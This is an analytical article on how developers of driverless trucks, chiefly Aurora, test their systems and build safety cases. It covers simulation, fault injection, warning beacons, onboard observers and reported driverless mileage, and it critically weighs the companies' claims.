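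Suppose a fleet drives 3 million miles without meeting anyone lying in the lane. By the rule of three, such encounters could still happen as often as once every million miles. If the company expands to 20 million miles a year, its trucks could meet 20 people a year in a situation its road tests never included. Pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle made up 12% of the people killed in large-truck crashes in 2024, according to NHTSA, so a company cannot ignore them just because its trucks seldom meet them on the highway.

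On the track, staff can vary the person's position, clothing and lighting, but they can only test situations they have thought of.

### Known and unknown dangers

Aurora organizes its search for such situations around ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't handle a situation. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. Aurora's categories of known and unknown, safe and unsafe scenarios come from ISO 21448, and the examples below are the company's own.

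| | The ADS handles it safely | The ADS does not |
|---|---|---|
| Designers know about it | A disabled vehicle on the shoulder | Icy roads |
| Designers don't know about it | A helicopter landing on the highway | An oversized load, such as windmill blades, that no designer had considered |

The bottom row is hard to illustrate because a situation is no longer unknown once someone describes it. Aurora has already encountered oversized loads and says its system can handle them. The company acknowledges that unknown, unsafe situations are hard to imagine and contribute to the remaining risk.

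Supervised driving can give a rough idea of how many dangerous situations engineers have not yet listed, though nobody can count them directly. Suppose the crews and automatic checks find ten new ones in 500,000 miles. If new ones kept appearing at that rate, a fleet driving 20 million miles a year would meet 400 a year. The rate should fall as engineers deal with the more common situations, and a company could wait for it to fall before removing the driver. The rate would still leave out situations that neither the crews nor the checks recognized as dangerous.

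### Testing the developers' answer

Aurora tries to make up for the shortage of miles by simulating dangerous situations. It replays and varies events from the road, and it also builds scenarios its trucks have never encountered, using a federal classification of pre-crash situations that NHTSA compiled from police-reported collisions. The company says it has run its system through millions of these scenarios.

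Simulation is a sensible way to use testing effort because a truck might have to drive for years to meet one car crossing the median, while a simulator can produce a thousand such encounters in an afternoon, each at a slightly different speed and angle. But these encounters are not independent tests. If the simulated truck brakes better than the real one, all of them contain the same error.

The typology also describes how human drivers crash. It includes many situations that any driver has to handle, such as a car cutting in or a vehicle stopped ahead, but it is less helpful for faults peculiar to software. For example, TuSimple's truck swerved because the computer carried out an old command. A list of human crashes would include vehicles leaving the road, but not for that reason.

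Aurora also examined fatal collisions involving human-driven heavy trucks on its launch route between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022, and recreated them in simulation from the available data. In 29 of them, its automated driving system could have been driving the vehicle that initiated the collision. Aurora concluded that the system would have prevented all 29.

The result is encouraging because these were real fatal crashes on the road where the trucks would run. If it is right, the software avoids many of the mistakes that human truckers make there. But Aurora does not publish the individual reconstructions, so outsiders can't check the assumptions behind them, and crash records seldom show exactly when each vehicle began to brake or move over. The result also depends on when the simulation begins. If it starts half a minute before the crash, a cautious ADS may never get into the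 dangerous position, but if it starts two seconds before, the ADS has to escape a situation the human driver created.

Even if the simulations are accurate, 29 successes don't prove that the ADS would prevent every such crash. If the 29 were a random sample of similar crashes, the ADS could still fail in up to about one in ten, by the rule of three. The 29 also aren't a sample of all fatal truck crashes, because Aurora's claim excludes those that another vehicle initiated. In those crashes, the truck has to react to someone else's mistake, and sometimes it can't avoid the collision.

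The engineers may also have known about the crashes while developing the software. A stricter test would use crashes that an outside group reconstructed and kept from the engineers until they finished the release.

A set of human crashes also leaves out trips that the human driver completed without trouble but on which the ADS would have crashed. Suppose truckers initiate half of their fatal crashes, and the ADS prevents all of those but none of the others. That would cut the fatal crash rate from 1.58 to 0.79 per 100 million miles. If the ADS also causes one new fatal crash every 100 million miles, through faults that human drivers don't have, the rate rises to 1.79, 13% higher than the human rate. To look for these new crashes, engineers also have to test the software on ordinary trips, including the many uneventful ones.

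## What testing and operating without a safety driver adds

A trip can also look uneventful because of what the safety driver did. If the driver hears a tire failing and has it changed at a truck stop, nobody learns whether the truck would have detected the problem by itself. Once the company removes the driver, it needs another way to detect such problems and get them fixed.

### Jobs that don't count as driving

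Waabi, another developer of self-driving trucks, gives an example in *From closed course to public roads* (2025). When people are aboard its trucks, they watch the system's diagnostics. If a reading suggests a problem, they take over, stop somewhere safe and work out whether to continue. The table lists other jobs of this kind, with the substitutes that Aurora and Waabi describe.

| Job in the cab | Substitute |
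|---|---|
| Noticing a failing tire or a warning light | Software that monitors the health of the truck and the ADS |
| Inspecting the truck and its load | Terminal staff, before and after the trip |
| Wiping a dirty sensor | Nozzles that spray it with air and washer fluid |
| Setting out warning triangles | Flashing beacons on the cab |
| Dealing with the police | Remote staff, a phone number and documents in a box on the truck |
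| Refueling | Service at the terminal, and later at truck stops |
| Switching on the ADS and restarting after a stop | Remote staff |
| Driving on when the ADS can't | Waiting, or a roadside crew |

Some of these substitutes should work better than a person. Software can check a hundred readings every second without lapses in attention. But it can check only what the truck has sensors for, whereas a trucker may smell a hot brake or hear a strap slapping against the trailer.

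Inspections by terminal staff work best when the developer controls both ends of the trip, which Aurora gave as an advantage of starting with runs between its own terminals. A year later, Aurora expected most of its 2026 revenue to come from runs between customers' facilities, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Somebody else may have to do the inspections there. The trips are also getting longer. Aurora's trucks cover the 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix in about 15 hours, according to *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* (Jacobs, 2026). A strap that loosens in the second hour could stay loose for the other 13 unless someone checks the load on the way.

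The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) doubts that any set of substitutes is enough. It told federal regulators that trucking needs a reliable option for when more complex systems fail, and "that is exactly when human drivers matter most", as quoted in Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). The association represents people whose jobs are at stake, but its argument is a good one. A person in the cab also does tasks that a developer hasn't thought to list and so can't replace, such as noticing that the trailer door has come open.

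People don't do all these jobs reliably either, and a tired driver may skip an inspection. While a company still has crews, it can make its list more complete by asking them to record everything they do besides taking over, including every time they get out of the truck and why. Aurora's annotations and Kodiak's end-of-run reports mostly concern the software's driving, so these jobs could easily go unrecorded.

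### Triangles and beacons

Setting out warning triangles is the job that has caused the most legal trouble, because a truck with no one aboard can't do it. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, federal rules require the driver to set out three warning devices within ten minutes. One goes about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side, and the others go about 100 feet behind it and 100 feet ahead.

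In 2023, Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) for permission to use beacons on the cab instead of placing warning devices on the road around a stopped truck. The agency refused in December 2024 because the request lacked "necessary monitoring controls". Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 after the agency granted a temporary waiver. On 7 October 2026, a five-year exemption took effect for any carrier that operates Level 4 trucks. According to Land Line, the agency had received more than 400 comments. Trucking associations and companies were among the supporters, while safety groups, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) and individual truckers objected.

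Warning triangles have an advantage on hills and bends. A car at 65 mph covers 100 feet in about a second, so a triangle 100 feet behind a stopped truck can come into view a second before the truck does. Beacons don't provide that extra second, and they sit at the front of a vehicle that may be 72 feet long. But they can start flashing as soon as the truck stops, whereas a driver has ten minutes to place triangles. If 1,000 vehicles an hour are passing, about 170 could go by in that time. Beacons also don't require anyone to walk along the shoulder.

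OOIDA asked what would happen if the truck was on its side or its lights had failed. FMCSA replied that warning triangles also fall over, and that drivers sometimes misplace them or are too badly hurt to place them. The agency had no data suggesting that warning beacons fail more often. It was right to compare beacons with triangles as people use them, but a lack of data doesn't show that the two are equally reliable.

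More seriously, an electrical failure could both stop the truck and put out its beacons, while a triangle needs no power. Aurora gives its trucks redundant power systems, which should make this unlikely. A developer could test the beacons by cutting a truck's main power on a track and timing how long they stay lit. They would have to last until a roadside crew arrived.

### Why fallback needs its own tests

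When something breaks on a driverless truck, the ADS has to go through several steps without help:

1. Detect the fault.
2. Work out how serious it is and which other systems still work.
3. Choose a response and a place to stop.
4. Drive there.
5. Stay safely stopped until someone clears the truck to continue or comes to fetch it.

Aurora's fault management system runs constant health checks and links each kind of failure to a response that engineers chose in advance. The truck tries to reach a "preferred pullover" on a frontage road, just off the highway, instead of stopping on the shoulder. If the fault goes away before the truck stops, the truck carries on. If the truck has already stopped, a remote specialist must approve it before it drives again.

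The third step can require a difficult judgment. Suppose a truck loses one of its sensors three miles before the next frontage road. At 45 mph, it would take four minutes to get there, driving with a poorer view of its surroundings. It could reach the shoulder in 20 seconds, but would then be stopped beside fast traffic, perhaps for hours.

In supervised testing, the safety driver usually chooses where to stop after a fault. An alert sounds, the driver takes the wheel, and the log records that the ADS detected the fault and began to slow the truck, but not whether it would have found a good place to stop.

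Suppose a fault serious enough to require a stop occurs once every 20,000 miles. A fleet would have 25 of these faults in 500,000 supervised miles. If safety drivers finish 20 of the stops by hand, engineers see the trucks complete only five themselves. Even if all five go well, the true failure rate for these stops could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A driverless fleet covering 20 million miles a year would have 1,000 such faults with nobody aboard to help. Engineers therefore have to cause faults deliberately instead of waiting for them.

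### Faults put in on purpose

Aurora tested its fault management system on public roads in 2022, according to *Aurora successfully demonstrates AV fault management system* (James, 2022). While trucks were driving at highway speeds, engineers introduced artificial faults that the ADS interpreted as sensor damage. The trucks turned on their hazard lights, slowed down and pulled over without human involvement. Aurora had first tested the system extensively in simulation.

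Injecting this kind of fault is much safer than making a truck swerve to test whether its driver is awake. The real sensors presumably still worked, so the worst likely result was an awkward stop. Engineers can also repeat the same fault in light and heavy traffic, uphill, in the dark, or just before an exit.

Because the engineers told the ADS that a sensor was damaged, the tests mainly covered how it responded. A real sensor may fail gradually as mud builds up on it, and the ADS has to detect when the data has become too poor to trust. James doesn't report how many faults the engineers injected or whether any of the stops went badly, so the demonstration shows that the trucks could pull over but not how reliably.

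Fault management also can't catch everything that a safety driver catches, because it has to recognize that something is wrong before it can respond. In the barrel example, the lidar and computers were working, and the filter did what it was programmed to do. Every health check would have passed while the truck drove toward the closed lane. A safety driver can brake for the barrels without knowing whether the cause is a broken part or a bad design.

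### Driver-out runs on closed tracks

A developer can test a truck with no one in it on a closed track before doing so on a highway. Aurora showed such runs to analysts, investors and journalists in Pittsburgh in March 2024. *Prioritizing Safety* (Beuse, 2024) reports that the driverless truck recognized a police vehicle's lights and stopped when signaled to pull over, and that it stopped on the shoulder when a tire blew out.

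Aurora also moved a mannequin into the truck's path from behind an obstruction. The first time, the truck moved over several lanes to avoid it. The second time, another moving vehicle blocked the lane change, so the truck braked and stopped in front of the mannequin. Running both tests was more informative than running either one alone, because the truck had to choose a different response when it couldn't change lanes.

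Aurora chose the events for these demonstrations, and the audience included investors. Beuse, the company's head of safety, doesn't say which tire burst, how fast the truck was going or how many rehearsals went wrong. A burst front tire can pull a truck sideways. The truck may be easier to control when a trailer tire bursts, but the burst may be harder to detect.

Waabi ran its trucks with nobody aboard at a track in Phoenix in October 2025. It first had to add backup power, computing, steering and braking to a small fleet, because manufacturers' own trucks with such backups did not yet have all the approvals they needed. It also built a system for starting the trucks remotely. Remote staff give the trucks only high-level instructions, such as a new route, because a network delay or outage could make remote control of the steering or brakes dangerous.

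A company could learn much of this with a person aboard who agreed to do nothing. But that person might still press a button out of habit, or clear a warning before anyone had checked whether the truck could clear it itself. With the cab empty, engineers discover any such task that still needs a person, because the truck gets stuck.

TuSimple's crash is a reason to examine restarts closely. Aurora's fault management system can prevent the ADS from engaging when a check fails. Operating without a crew removes the risk that someone on board will skip a step in the restart procedure, but it also leaves nobody there to correct the steering if an old command remains after the restart.

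### How the safety case changes

Aurora's safety case for driverless operation can't rely on the claims about operators and controllability in its case for supervised operation. Those claims support the conclusion that a person will usually stop the automated driving system in time if it does something dangerous.

A made-up example shows how much the company may have to replace. Suppose the ADS fails dangerously 100 times in a million miles, and the safety driver catches all but ten of those failures. The company then removes the driver, and the fault management system catches 50 of the 90 failures the driver would have caught, mainly the ones in which a component has broken. The other 40 get through, which raises the total from ten to 50. To keep other motorists as safe as they were during testing, the company would have to make the ADS fail only a fifth as often.

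The replacement claims need several kinds of evidence. Engineers have to show through tests that the ADS drives well enough throughout its ODD, and through fault tests that it can stop safely. They also have to show that the backup steering and brakes won't fail at the same time and for the same reason as the main ones.

A driverless truck also has to handle the aftermath of a crash. When a car hit an Aurora truck between Fort Worth and El Paso, the vehicle operator pulled over. Without an operator, the truck has to detect the impact, stop, notify a remote specialist and then lock itself in place so that it can't move while firefighters work around it. Aurora's trucks flash amber lights to show that it is safe to approach.

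Removing the operator weakens some claims that seem to have little to do with driving. Aurora counts its vehicle operators among its defenses against cyberattacks because it trains them to report irregular behavior. Remote staff and fleet managers have the same training, but they can't feel the truck behaving strangely.

Driverless trucks still depend on people, though many of them now work outside the truck. If a terminal worker misses a worn tire, or a remote specialist clears a truck that should have stayed put, no driver is there to notice. The company therefore also needs evidence about how it trains these workers.

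### Edge Case's review

Aurora writes a new safety case, or extends an old one, when it changes the truck or its operating conditions. It closed a safety case for a new truck and new hardware before launching them in July 2026. The assessment company Edge Case had recently reviewed Aurora's safety case and, according to Aurora, found it "well-structured, substantively aligned with leading industry best practices, and actively maintained" (quoted in Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*).

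This evidence is useful because a badly structured safety case can hide a missing step, and one that isn't maintained may describe software that the trucks no longer run. But the quoted findings concern how Aurora builds and maintains its safety case, which could be well structured and still rely on simulations that overstate how well the trucks brake. The findings don't show that Edge Case repeated any tests, checked the assumptions in the simulations or estimated how often the trucks would crash.

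Outsiders also have only what Aurora chose to quote. A full report would show which parts of the case the reviewers examined and what they criticized. If the reviewers listed weaknesses and Aurora published its responses, readers would have more reason to trust the overall verdict.

### The observer behind the wheel

Aurora launched its driverless service on 27 April 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. An observer rode in the back on some trips, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025). Less than a month later, the company moved the observer to the front because Paccar, the truck manufacturer, asked it to.

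Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said Paccar had asked for a human observer to return behind the wheel because of "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". He did not think the trucks needed one. The safety case included nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, and the trucks had driven more than 6,000 driverless miles. Paccar declined to comment for the Axios article *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*.

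There were other signs of disagreement. Axios noticed that the logo of Peterbilt, a Paccar brand, was missing or covered in Aurora's photographs of the launch. The short seller Bleecker Street Research had also suggested in a report that the two companies disagreed about when to launch. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so the report needs corroboration, but Paccar's request is consistent with it.

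Paccar's request is hard to reconcile with Aurora's description of the observer's job. If Paccar worried that a prototype part might fail on the highway, a person who never touched the controls would not make the truck any safer. Paccar may have expected the observer to step in if necessary, regardless of Aurora's rules. Or it may have wanted someone there for legal reasons, or to move the truck quickly after a breakdown. Neither company has explained which part was involved, so outsiders can't tell which reason is correct.

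Observers stayed in Aurora's driverless trucks for more than a year. On 22 July 2026, the company introduced its second-generation trucks, built by International, with nobody in the front seats. FreightWaves reports that an observer had ridden along in the rest of the driverless fleet. It cites Morgan Stanley analysts who said that neither Paccar nor Volvo had yet fully approved running trucks without one.

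### What an observer can still report

On some trips, a member of Aurora's roadside team may still ride in the back of the new trucks. According to a company blog post that Lockridge cites, this person gathers feedback and helps with breakdowns, but does not drive or supervise the driving. Aurora therefore seems to think a person can be useful to engineers without being able to intervene.

An observer's feedback is in one way better than a safety driver's, because the observer doesn't interrupt the ADS. When a safety driver brakes for a merging car, engineers have to simulate what the ADS would have done. If an observer feels uneasy about the same car and does nothing, the log records what the ADS did and how the motorist reacted. The observer can add that the truck left too little room, or that a rattle began just before the lane change.

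But an observer has much less reason to pay attention than a safety driver, who has to watch the road to prevent crashes and even then may lose concentration. The observer will probably miss more, especially from a rear seat with a poor view of the mirrors. Aurora hasn't said whether its observers have a display or how they record what they notice. Without a defined task, they may report mostly discomfort and obvious mistakes.

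Having an observer aboard can also keep engineers from seeing part of what would happen to an empty truck after a stop. In 2025, Aurora put observers on trips likely to run into bad weather, which the trucks weren't yet allowed to drive in. A truck would pull over by itself, and the observer could then switch it to manual and finish the trip. The stop tested the first four steps of the fallback, but not a long wait on the shoulder. If the observer drove away after five minutes and a roadside crew would have taken two hours, an empty truck would have spent 24 times as long beside passing traffic.

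A company that wants both the feedback and a fair test could ask observers to stay in their seats after a stop unless there is an emergency. The remote staff and roadside crew would then have to recover the truck as if the cab were empty.

### The driverless record

Aurora has by far the longest public record of driverless trucking on American highways.

| Date | Total driverless miles | Reported by |
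|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 6,000 | Heavy Duty Trucking |
| Early October 2025 | More than 100,000 | Aurora |
| January 2026 | More than 250,000 | Aurora |
| April 2026 | More than 370,000 | Aurora |
| End of June 2026 | Nearly 440,000 | Lockridge |
| October 2026 | More than 500,000 | Financial Express |

All of these figures come from the company. They are far too small to show anything about fatal crashes, but they show that the trucks can complete ordinary trips many times without a safety driver.

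Most of the miles were driven with an observer in the cab, though. Aurora had driven nearly 440,000 of them before it introduced the trucks that run without one. If the October total was only slightly above 500,000, the new trucks had driven at most about 60,000 miles by then, and probably fewer because the older trucks were still running.

Aurora's monthly mileage also fell, from about 40,000 between January and April to apparently about 20,000 between June and October. In spring, some of its trucks were averaging more than 4,000 miles a week each, so two or three trucks running constantly at that rate could have driven all 40,000 miles. The company had planned to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, but finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reports that supply delays and quality checks on components held up assembly. The investor article *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026) reports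 that in early December, Aurora had just over 20 trucks built or in its fleet and planned to add 20 a week. At that rate, it would end the year with about 100.

(Land Line gives a driverless fleet of 109 at the time of Aurora's exemption request in April. That is hard to reconcile with the ten driverless trucks Jacobs reported early in the year, unless it included trucks that Aurora was running with safety drivers or had not yet finished.)

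As of April 2026, Aurora reported no "Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". It had made the same claim at 100,000 miles. This wording doesn't rule out collisions in which other vehicles hit the trucks, and Aurora decides which collisions to attribute to its system. Waymo's replays from Phoenix suggest that a careful driver might avoid some collisions that are other people's fault. Readers would need a description of every collision, including those Aurora blames on others, to judge its claim.

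Aurora also reports that its driverless loads were always on time. That suggests few trucks spent hours on the shoulder, but an observer could have driven a stopped truck to its destination and kept it on schedule. In the shareholder letter with the April figures, Aurora doesn't say how often trucks pulled over, how many needed remote assistance or how many finished a trip under manual control. Those numbers would be more useful than the mileage for judging how well the substitutes work. A few specialists couldn't support thousands of trucks that each needed advice every 50 miles, even if they never hit anything.

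Outsiders also know very little about what problems Aurora found only after launch. The company has since widened its ODD, first to night driving and later to rain, but it already knew about those limits. A lawsuit may reveal more. Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight in a cargo van, challenged the earlier beacon waivers in a federal appeals court, which refused to suspend them on 5 October 2026. He then claimed to have internal documents and videos from a current employee about Aurora's operations and employee safety. Two days later, Aurora asked the court to seal them. By 8 October, the public couldn't view his filing in the court's electronic records, so nobody outside the case could assess the allegations.

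TuSimple's crash in Tucson came only four months after its driverless trip across Arizona, which is a reason not to infer too much from a clean driverless run.

### Kodiak and Volvo

Kodiak plans to follow Aurora in running driverless trucks on the highway between Dallas and Houston. On 8 September 2026, Kodiak AI (2026) said its safety case was 93% ready and that it was on track to launch by the end of the year. Its trucks now complete the run from Lancaster, just south of Dallas, to Houston without intervention, according to WBAP's *Kodiak Picks Dallas-Houston For Driverless Long-Haul Launch* (2026). Its chief executive, Don Burnette, repeated the year-end target in an interview covered in Hays's *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks* (2026). In December, Kodiak had still not made its driverless highway debut.

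Runs without intervention are good evidence that the ADS can handle an ordinary trip on that route. They provide almost no evidence about fallback, because the truck never has to stop itself on a trip where nothing breaks. Kodiak would need separate fault tests to evaluate fallback, and a company under pressure to meet a year-end date should be especially careful not to treat smooth runs as a substitute.

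Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which uses Aurora's ADS in Volvo-built trucks, plans to remove its safety drivers in Texas in the first quarter of 2027. FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to remove safety drivers in Q1 2027* reports that the company has about 20 trucks and aims to have more than 300 by the end of that year. Sasko Cuklev, who runs the company's highway operations, said he would rather spend a few extra months than rush.

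For now, Aurora's automated driving system runs between Dallas and Houston in Volvo trucks with safety drivers and in International trucks without them. The trucks differ, and the software releases may too, but engineers could still compare how often each group brakes hard, pulls over or requests remote help on the same highway. If the supervised trucks pull over less often, the logs may show what their drivers have been doing to prevent it.
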